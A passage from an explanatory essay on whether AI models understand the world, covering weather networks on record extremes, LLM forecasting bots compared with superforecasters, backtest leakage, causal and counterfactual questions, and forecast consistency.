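The left side is the push on the air towards the low pressure at the centre, where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the centre and g is the acceleration of gravity. The right side is the outward push on air circling at speed V, which is the centrifugal force plus a term with f for the Earth's rotation. The two sides balance in ERA5, but within about 200 km of the centre they did not balance in the forecasts, even for networks trained on every storm. A network can therefore forecast a cyclone's strength fairly well without representing this relationship correctly, much as the orbit network predicted the planets' motion without Newton's law.

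Sun and colleagues expect newer networks to have the same trouble with unprecedented storms, because those networks learn in basically the same way. That is plausible, but they tested only FourCastNet, which they chose partly because training it takes little compute.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used real record-breaking weather instead of deleted data. For each point on land and each month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. They collected every case in 2020 that broke these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can break records at hundreds of points on several days, so these cases are not all separate events.

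Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast and two Chinese networks, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES on temperature at most ranges, and all three networks beat it on wind. For record-breaking weather, HRES beat all three almost everywhere. The networks predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The researchers describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

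Wessel and colleagues replied in October 2026 that much of this comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. The three networks each give a single number and trained to minimise squared error, so the number is an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a city will reach 36 °C tomorrow and a 30% chance that it will reach 42 °C. The best single number by that standard is

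0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 42 = 37.8 °C

If the city's record is 40 °C, this forecast shows no new record, although a 30% chance of one would justify a warning. A physics-based run can show 42 °C because it simulates one possible outcome. AIFS's single forecasts share the first forecast's weakness. Moldovan and colleagues found that these forecasts predict too many partly cloudy skies and too few clear or fully overcast ones.

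Averaging probably isn't the whole explanation. Its effect should be smallest a day or so ahead, when little is uncertain, but Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap in short-range forecasts.

A fairer test uses networks that produce an ensemble of forecasts. Wessel and colleagues tested two from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on record heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

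| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical corrections | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

In London on 19 July 2022, during a heatwave that broke records across Europe, the temperature was higher than in any of the physics-based forecasts made 36 hours earlier. The networks, especially WeatherGen, had given substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value. The statistical corrections in the second row removed most of the complete misses, so much of the physics-based ensemble's problem was a bias that people already know how to reduce, but the networks' probabilities were still better after these corrections.

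These results depend on which data the forecasts are scored against. Two ECMWF reconstructions of 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 cases of record heat, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead of the data on which the networks had last trained, the physics-based ensemble did better on records three days ahead, and the networks did better at three and a half days. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the networks did better at both ranges. Even so, about half of the stations' records were hotter than every forecast from the networks, while 62 to 63% were hotter than every forecast from the physics-based ensemble.

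*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent ensemble networks on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on the physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. These networks had strong storms in their training data, so their success doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' findings. Networks can also forecast rare behaviour poorly when it breaks no record. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly.

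Whether similar events have happened elsewhere helps reconcile the findings on heat and cyclones. A temperature unprecedented in London is ordinary in Baghdad, and the training data contains both cities. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions. AIFS forecast the January 2025 snowfall on the American Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model did. Moldovan and colleagues, who chose this example themselves, say the event had no clear parallel in the training data, but snowstorms are common farther north. When Sun and colleagues removed storms from the training data so that no counterpart remained anywhere in the tropics, the forecasts of such storms failed badly.

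Weather networks can therefore model current weather that was absent from their training data, often better than forecasts based on physical equations. Their errors can grow when the weather exceeds past extremes, especially when no event with the same mechanism has been as extreme anywhere.

Developers may be able to push that limit back by training networks on simulated events as well as real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding extreme events simulated by physics-based models. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions until their weather model produced a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the American East Coast in 2012. The pressure in the simulated storm fell more than 20 hPa lower than in Sandy. A network trained on such storms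 would have examples of extremes nobody has observed, provided the model simulated their behavior accurately.

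## Forecasting events that have not happened yet

Researchers can test a language model on world events the way meteorologists test a weather network, by recording its forecast and waiting for the outcome. If a question is still open when the model answers, the model can't have memorised the answer or found it online. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that runs such tests, points out that this protects the tests from contamination.

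A model can still score well by predicting the usual outcome. One that answered "no" every time it was asked whether a government would fall this month would nearly always be right. Its score therefore means little until it is compared with the scores of good human forecasters on the same questions, or at least similar ones.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters of world events usually give probabilities, which researchers often grade with the Brier score, as they did for forecasts of record heat. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8. If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

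If the real chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the score will on average be

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the term p(1 − p), which comes from luck. The other term is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating worsens a forecaster's average score in the long run. It often improves the score on a single question, though. When the real chance is 0.8, a forecast of 0.95 scores better than a forecast of 0.8 four times out of five, and much worse the other time. Comparing forecasters fairly therefore takes many questions.

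### From a question to a number

Superforecasters are people whose track records place them among the most accurate forecasters of world events. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), an AI superforecaster is usually a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long research process.

Metaculus runs some simple bots of this kind. The model receives the question, the exact rules for deciding the answer, today's date and a news service's summary of recent reports. Following a prompt that Metaculus has published, it writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, then gives a probability. The prompt includes a reminder to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

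More elaborate systems break the question into sub-questions. If the question is whether Venezuela will hold a presidential election this year, the sub-questions might be what the constitution requires, who controls the electoral council, and how soon other countries voted after losing a president. A system from the company Cassi AI generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

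Forecasting agents can research much more than headlines. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's agent interpreted election results in Amharic from documents of Ethiopia's electoral board. The agent also monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so developers combine several. The system in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* makes five separate attempts at a question and averages their log-odds. For example, if one attempt gives 50% (odds of 1 to 1) and another gives 90% (9 to 1), the combined odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. The system then corrects for habitual timidity or boldness with a method called Platt scaling:

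new log-odds = a + b × (old log-odds)

Developers choose a and b to fit questions whose outcomes they already know. If a is 0 and b is 2, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and the forecast moves from 75% to 90%. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

Search makes a much bigger difference. The same review reports that removing search from a system called AIA Forecaster made its Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test. The system's accuracy depended mostly on its context, as expected if the weights contain little about the present. Old weights still reduce accuracy, however. On a benchmark called Daily Oracle, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged, and giving them retrieved articles reduced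 the decline but did not eliminate it.

### Training on what happened

Sutton complains that language models learn what people say and not what happens. Developers can partly answer this by training a model on outcomes. They take a question whose outcome is already known, give the model only material from before the event, and have it forecast the event's probability. A reward based on the Brier score would be −0.04 for a forecast of 0.8 if the event happened and −0.64 if it didn't. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to use reasoning that earned high rewards, without anyone having to show it how to reason about the question.

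*AI Forecasting in 2026* describes several models trained on outcomes, including OpenForecaster, from a Max Planck group. Another, Foresight-32B, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions held back from its training, while the much larger Qwen3-235B, which had no such training, scored 0.211. Mantic, a British start-up, used a similar method on an open model from OpenAI. The model then matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a backtest, a test on past events whose outcomes the testers hide from the system.

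The test questions differed from the training questions, so the models must have learned something about weighing evidence that carried over. According to the review, OpenForecaster, Foresight-32B and a third such model did not match the best general models of their time. Most leading systems still get their forecasts from large general-purpose models.

### From clear defeats to near ties

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions. A program generates half of the questions, called "dataset questions", from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half, called "market questions", come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability.

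In the benchmark's original 200-question comparison in 2024, expert forecasters beat the best language model. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such tests (p < 0.001). The experts were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers that result important because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions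 suit systems that can look up a lot of data.

Bots came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A year earlier, Metaculus's own bot came 37th. The questions covered the price of oil, restrictions on data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak linked to the ship MV Hondius would affect at least five people who had not been passengers. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours on it.

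The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters. Metaculus runs a stricter test in FutureEval, where a team of ten professionals, called Pros, forecasts the same questions as the bots. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots and combines the ten best bots' forecasts into a team forecast. In the table, a score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

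| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6, inferred from the p-value |

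The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year, and then most of the gap closed between two tournaments. In February 2026, Metaculus had projected that single AI models with a standard prompt, which are weaker than the bot team, would pass the Pros by mid-2027.

### Why a tiny gap is not a tie

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points between the bots and the Pros. This means that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in 93.5% of such tournaments. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good. The result fits equal skill very well, but it also fits many other possibilities.

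Metaculus's test divides the average gap between the Pros and the bots by its standard error, which measures how much that average would vary from one set of questions to another. In the summer tournament, a gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The confidence interval is therefore wide, and the Pros could really be about six points better than the bots or six points worse. The standard error in spring was only about 1.8 points, so although the summer gap was smaller, it is a less precise estimate of the real difference.

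The two published p-values also can't be compared directly. Spring's 0.247 is the chance of a gap at least that large in the Pros' favour, while summer's 0.935 is the chance of one in either direction. If spring's p-value also included both directions, it would be about 0.49.

To show that two teams are about equal, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say two points, and then collect enough questions for the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within two points of zero. Neither tournament comes close to meeting this standard, and Metaculus warns readers not to mistake its spring result for a tie.

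The spring results also suggest that the teams forecast differently. The Pros got the better score on 64% of the 99 questions, which would happen about once in 200 tournaments if each team had an even chance on every question. The bots nearly made up for this by winning their questions by larger margins. Perhaps the Pros had better judgement but suffered a few bad surprises. They may also have been slightly overconfident. A forecaster who says 0.95 when the real chance is 0.8 will outscore one who says 0.8 about four times out of five, but will lose by a larger margin the other time.

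Individual Pros remained ahead of most individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. However, professional forecasters now use language models for research, so the human forecasts involve some AI assistance.

The fair conclusion is that the large gap of 2025 has gone. Wilson's results leave open who is better now, and by how much.

### Good Judgment's objections

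The most detailed criticism of the ForecastBench result comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has money at stake. Its *Not So Fast* appeared about a week after the institute's announcement, and its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had made some of the same points in April.

ForecastBench's human baseline dates from July 2024, when the superforecasters answered their questions once, and developers have kept improving the AI systems since then. The two sides have also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for difficulty. Good Judgment says that the superforecasters had many questions and little time, worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Its clients typically get at least 16 forecasters working together on a question, and research from the original Good Judgment Project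 found that teams beat individuals.

This is the strongest objection. The institute warns that its comparison grows less reliable over time. It has scheduled a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and until those results are out, the parity claim depends on forecasts that 39 people wrote on one day two years earlier. Good Judgment expects the new round to make the comparison current but not to fix its design, because a single round still leaves out teamwork and revisions to forecasts.

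Good Judgment argues that dataset questions favour a machine with plenty of historical data, and that developers now know where those questions come from and can train for them. It thinks many market questions are little better. Two of the institute's own examples are whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these "dataset questions in market clothing", very different from the new geopolitical crises its clients ask about.

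The examples are weaker evidence than Good Judgment suggests. A sports database will settle the Messi question after the tournament, but a forecaster can't look up the answer there beforehand, and any fair forecasting question needs some record that will settle it. The objection is stronger when it is about novelty, because past frequencies are a good guide to July temperatures but a poor one to what follows the capture of a president. Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, goes further and says that when data is sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition", but people also have only past information to work from.

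ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Its typical forecast was within half a percentage point of the market price, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Good Judgment notes that a model can score well this way without showing any forecasting ability of its own. It also notes that the institute's July announcement did not discuss the problem.

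Good Judgment supports this last objection with a test by the Financial Times, which ran an AI system on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market, and its explanations mentioned relying heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% for a while. The superforecasters were right, but a correct forecast of 92% gets a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with a perfect score of 0 for a correct forecast of 100%, so one such meeting shows little difference in accuracy between them.

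*Not So Fast* also cited Metaculus's Pros, saying they had led in every tournament "by a large margin". That was a fair description of the results through 2025, but the Pros no longer have a large margin in the spring and summer 2026 results, which Metaculus published in September and December.

### How much is copying?

The source of a good forecast matters a great deal in the dispute about current events. A model that repeats a market price passes on other people's assessment of the situation, much as ChatGPT passed on reporters' accounts of the Maduro raid.

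Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, used ForecastBench's scoring rule to work out what copying would earn. The benchmark reports a Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess:

Brier Index = (1 − √(adjusted Brier score)) × 100

For market questions, the adjustment compares each forecast with the market price on the day forecasts are due. Forecasters see the price from ten days earlier. Dominus calculated what each price would score if someone submitted it as a forecast.

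| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price that forecasters saw, unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench tests these models without news. When they also had no market price, they did barely better than guessing, so their weights alone were almost no help. Giving them the price made their forecasts far better, but still worse on average than the price itself.

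Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts separately. 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The post overstates this result when it says that the 442 lost to the price "they were handed". The test used the price on the due date, which reflected ten more days of news than the price in the prompt.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Without the correction, both beat it, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus defends leaving out the correction for these two because other people had named them before the analysis. That argument is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled out its system for scoring high on largely the same questions, so some of its edge may be luck.

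Still, copying one price can't explain Cassi's score, because its system did better than both the price in its prompt and the newer one it might have looked up. It may have combined prices from several markets, which would take more skill but still rely heavily on other people's forecasts. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some used them. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

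Profits are another sign of independent judgement, since nobody can make money by agreeing with the market. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch has gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000 by betting where its AI's forecasts differ from the market's. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These examples are subject to selection bias, because thousands of people bet and those who lost small sums were not reported in the news.

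FutureEval gives better evidence of independent judgement, because the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts and many of its questions are narrower than those that markets usually cover. Bots can still look up a market price where one exists, so a proper test would have to hide all prices from them or score only how much their forecasts improve on the price.

### Backtests and leaked answers

Waiting for events takes months, so developers often use backtests, which ask a system to forecast past events from a snapshot of old data. A start-up can check its bot's results, change the instructions and run it again on the same questions, which human forecasters can't do because they would remember the outcomes. But backtests lack the main advantage of open questions, because the answers already exist and can reach the system in several ways.

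The answer may be in the model's weights if the event happened before its cutoff. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't help much. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, cited in *AI Forecasting in 2026*, measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know. Vintage models avoid this leak, but they are far less capable. Search can also return the answer, for instance when a newspaper updates an old article and the search engine keeps the original date.

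Even the choice of questions can reveal outcomes. Suppose somebody in early 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, and one of them is "Will Maduro lose power before 2030?" The question can be in the collection only if he did, because otherwise it would still be open. A model could answer correctly by noticing this, without knowing anything about Venezuela.

Early claims that AI had matched the best forecasters depended on tests on past questions. Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. Before Platt scaling, the system scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd, and the researchers did not apply the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. Another researcher could not reproduce the advantage on different questions.

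AIA Forecaster was tested more carefully. It scored 0.108 in a backtest on ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111, and its developers estimated that 1.65% of its search results leaked information. If each forecast used 20 search results and leaks were independent, 28% of forecasts would include at least one leak. Leaking the answers to 3% of the questions would be enough to produce the whole 0.003 advantage. The developers also ran a live test on 64 markets, but they say this was too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's.

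Backtests remain useful for comparing two versions of the same bot, since both may benefit from the same leaks. But they provide much weaker evidence than FutureEval or the Metaculus Cup that a network can forecast events it has no record of.

### What good forecasts can settle

The live results are strong evidence that a network can form a correct picture of a new situation. To forecast how many people an outbreak will infect, a bot has to use information about the outbreak so far, which is too recent to be in its weights. A bot that was badly wrong about the present would be unlikely to perform close to the level of ten professionals over 99 questions. The effect of removing search also supports this conclusion, although some of what search provides is other people's forecasts.

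Like the new proofs, the results refute the claim that networks only copy their training data. They are weaker evidence against the more careful claim that networks interpolate. Much of forecasting means finding similar past events and adjusting for what is different this time. *Telling the Future* describes this as AI's great advantage, since a model can check historical frequencies for almost every part of a question, while a person has to take shortcuts. The questions resolve within a few months and mostly resemble earlier ones, so a bot could reach the level of the Pros mostly by interpolating well.

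The sceptic's case is stronger where the past is a bad guide. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems, so if mathematicians accept November's proof, the forecast scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, nearly the worst possible. One such miss is unremarkable, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a flaw in the method. Human forecasters made the same mistake, so it doesn't reveal a weakness peculiar to neural networks.

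As with the barometer, accuracy doesn't show whether a forecaster understands causes. A bot might give a high probability of unrest after a president's capture because unrest has usually followed such events, or because it has inferred who commands the army and who is no longer getting paid. Either approach could produce a forecast of 70% and earn the same Brier score. The forecasts would differ if somebody changed one of the causes, so researchers also ask models conditional and causal questions.

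## What-if questions and consistency as tests of understanding

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) writes as follows:

- Association, P(y | x): how likely is y, given that x happened?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how likely would y be if somebody made x happen?
- Counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ actually happened, how likely would y have been if x had happened instead?

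Suppose the authorities in Caracas declare a curfew on some nights, mostly when they expect trouble. These invented figures give the number of nights with street violence, out of 200 nights in all:

| | With a curfew | Without a curfew |
|---|---|---|
| Tense nights | 40 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Calm nights | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All nights | 41 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

Violence is almost twice as common on curfew nights, so curfews look harmful. But most curfew nights were tense to begin with, and on tense and calm nights alike there was less violence with a curfew than without one. Half of all nights were tense, so a curfew every night would give

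P(violence | do(curfew)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%

and no curfews at all would give 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. This calculation assumes that tension is the only thing that affects both curfews and violence. In *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025), an intervention means replacing whatever normally determines x with a fixed value and leaving everything else alone. Here it breaks the link from tension to curfews.

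"If there is a curfew tonight, how likely is violence?" and "Would a curfew cause violence?" are different questions. The right answer to the first is 41%, because authorities tend to impose curfews when they expect trouble. But the curfew reduces violence, so the answer to the second is no.

It is even harder to answer the counterfactual question of whether a tense night with a curfew and no violence would have been violent without the curfew. Even with the assumption about tension, the table only narrows the probability to between 40% and 100%. It is 40% if curfews never provoke violence, and higher if they provoke it on some nights and prevent it on others.

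Critics can cite the causal hierarchy theorem to support the claim that networks predict without grasping causes. Richens and Everitt explain in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that, under this theorem, associations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. A network that had learned only from passive records would face that limit. But news and science writing also report experiments, sanctions that governments imposed and then lifted, and people's conclusions about what caused what. A person who learned about Venezuela only by reading would face much the same limit as the network.

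### Conditional forecasts

Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether models' skill at ordinary forecasting carried over to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chances of a stock market crash. The models did significantly worse on these, apparently because they partly misunderstood what a conditional question means. The result became public in November 2026 in a brief description without scores, so it is hard to know how much of the gap came from misunderstanding and how much from the questions being harder.

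The institute's researchers expect models to improve gradually at answering conditional questions. They thought current systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. A new benchmark should give a better measure in 2027.

A separate study suggests that models did not handle this kind of reasoning well in 2025. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many instructions on 100 ordinary ForecastBench questions. Only one instruction had a statistically significant effect after a correction for the number tested. A superforecaster had written it to make the models reason with conditional odds, and it made their forecasts less accurate.

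Companies already sell both kinds of forecast. FutureSearch's guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends one function for asking what happens if the world turns out a certain way, and another for what it calls causal questions, where the condition is the customer's own decision, such as which vendor to pick. The distinction is right, but offering a function for causal questions doesn't show that its answers are correct.

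In the curfew example, a forecaster could in principle build a causal forecast from conditional ones by estimating the chance of violence for every combination of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a person but feasible for a bot. *Outcome-Aware Agents* states that this works only if no omitted factor influences both the action and the outcome.

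The forecaster also has to let some things vary. If the bot held fixed the number of people on the streets at midnight, it would miss most of the curfew's effect, because a curfew works by emptying the streets. Choosing what to hold fixed therefore takes some understanding of the causes.

### Replaying a game with one thing changed

History happens only once, so nobody can observe what would have followed if the raid on Maduro had failed. The institute's researchers therefore use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which several civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. They can copy a saved game, change one thing and run both versions.

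*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests how well models forecast events in a computer strategy game. The computer plays each game to turn 60. The model then gets a report of roughly 300 lines on the state of the world, including each civilization's treasury, cities and army. It forecasts, for example, whether the Komi, who have 19 cities, will have more than 25 at turn 240. The models could read the reports almost perfectly. On 4,655 yes-or-no questions about the future, nine selected models had Brier scores, where lower is better, from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the best was only a little better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

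In two pilots, the researchers changed a saved game by switching a civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and told the models about the change. All nine models forecast the changed game better by taking the change into account, though the gains were small (0.013 to 0.062).

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, did worse. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the "if" described a change that made no difference, so the word "if" alone did not make its answers worse. When the "if" described the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%.

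These findings can both be true, because a model may forecast better when it is told of a change than when it isn't, and still do much worse than on an unaltered game. This fits the institute's earlier finding about conditional questions, although it isn't clear that the two come from the same test. The altered games may also have been harder to predict. Giving the model a report written from the altered game, with no "if", could test this. If it then forecast well, the difficulty would be in working out the effects of a hypothetical change, whereas continued bad forecasts would mean that the game itself was hard to predict.

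So far, the institute has published ordinary forecasts and these pilots, which Lee and colleagues call demonstrations. They have yet to release the questions about natural associations between events, which would let them compare all three types of forecast in the same worlds. They also suggest replaying each starting position many times with different random numbers, because one replay gives only one outcome, and the true effect of a change is a difference in probabilities across many replays.

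In a pilot with 24 questions about two games, ten members of the public had an average error of 0.171, compared with 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Combining their forecasts reduced the error to 0.154. However, these people were not experienced players, and none of the questions were about the altered games.

*ForecastBench-Sim* also cites a companion study, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), in which models estimated the amount that a civilization's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. In the longest-range forecasts, the treasury ended up below that amount about half the time. One would expect this from a forecaster that extends a trend and gives too little weight to the wars and conquests that could end it. It doesn't show that the models know nothing about the effects of war, since people who know that wars are expensive also fail to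 plan for them.

Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow simple scripts, so success in the game might not carry over to politics. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another Freeciv benchmark, warns that good scores do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

### Forecasts that have to add up

Some tests of a forecaster can be scored without knowing the outcome. Suppose a bot gives a 40% chance that Venezuela will hold a presidential election by the end of 2027 and, when asked separately, a 70% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%. A bot that bet on these numbers would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is an election and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there isn't. It would spend $1.10 on the two tickets and get back $1 whether or not the election happened.

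Now suppose the bot also gives a 45% chance that there will be an election and the opposition will win it. That can't be right either, because every future in which both things happen is one in which the election happens. If the chance of an election is 40% and the opposition would have an even chance of winning one, the joint probability is

P(election and win) = P(election) × P(win | election) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%

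Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, measured how inconsistent a good forecaster's predictions are. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones: the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 answered them all separately. A smaller model, trained for the purpose, then read each group of forecasts and GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revised the forecasts.

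| Rule | Typical error before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 22 points | 7 points |
| All the alternatives sum to 100% | 47 points | 15 points |

These figures are square roots of the average squared errors, so a few very bad cases count heavily. Even so, it is surprising that a system with respectable accuracy would give a set of alternatives probabilities that are out by 47 points. The revised forecasts were also more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.138 instead of 0.152.

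Some of the inconsistency is variation from one run to the next, since a bot that searches the web separately for each question may find different articles. But averaging ten runs per question reduced the errors in these sums by only 42%. If random variation explained all of the inconsistency, averaging should have removed about two-thirds of the error or more. The remaining error suggests that a question's wording systematically affects the answer, a form of the incoherence that Vafa and colleagues found in their taxi networks.

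Forecasters can easily make their forecasts consistent without making them better. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a bot that forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least one point and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least five. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts have improved, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and is now wrong.

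In their experiments, too, a language model that revised the forecasts without special training made them perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate. The trained model improved accuracy by 9.3% when it could read the reasoning behind each forecast, but by only 2.7% when it couldn't, so most of the benefit came from reconsidering the evidence. A bot that still described Maduro as governing from Caracas could also give perfectly consistent but wrong answers.

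Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work by Paleka and colleagues, who found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Consistency tests also give a result the same day.

People fail these tests too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave a higher average, although an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. A person who saw both questions together would be more likely to notice the problem,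 and so might a model. Comparisons between people and models should therefore present the questions in the same way.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

A model might correctly explain what a power vacuum is and then fail to recognise one in Venezuela. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studies failures of this sort. In its main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

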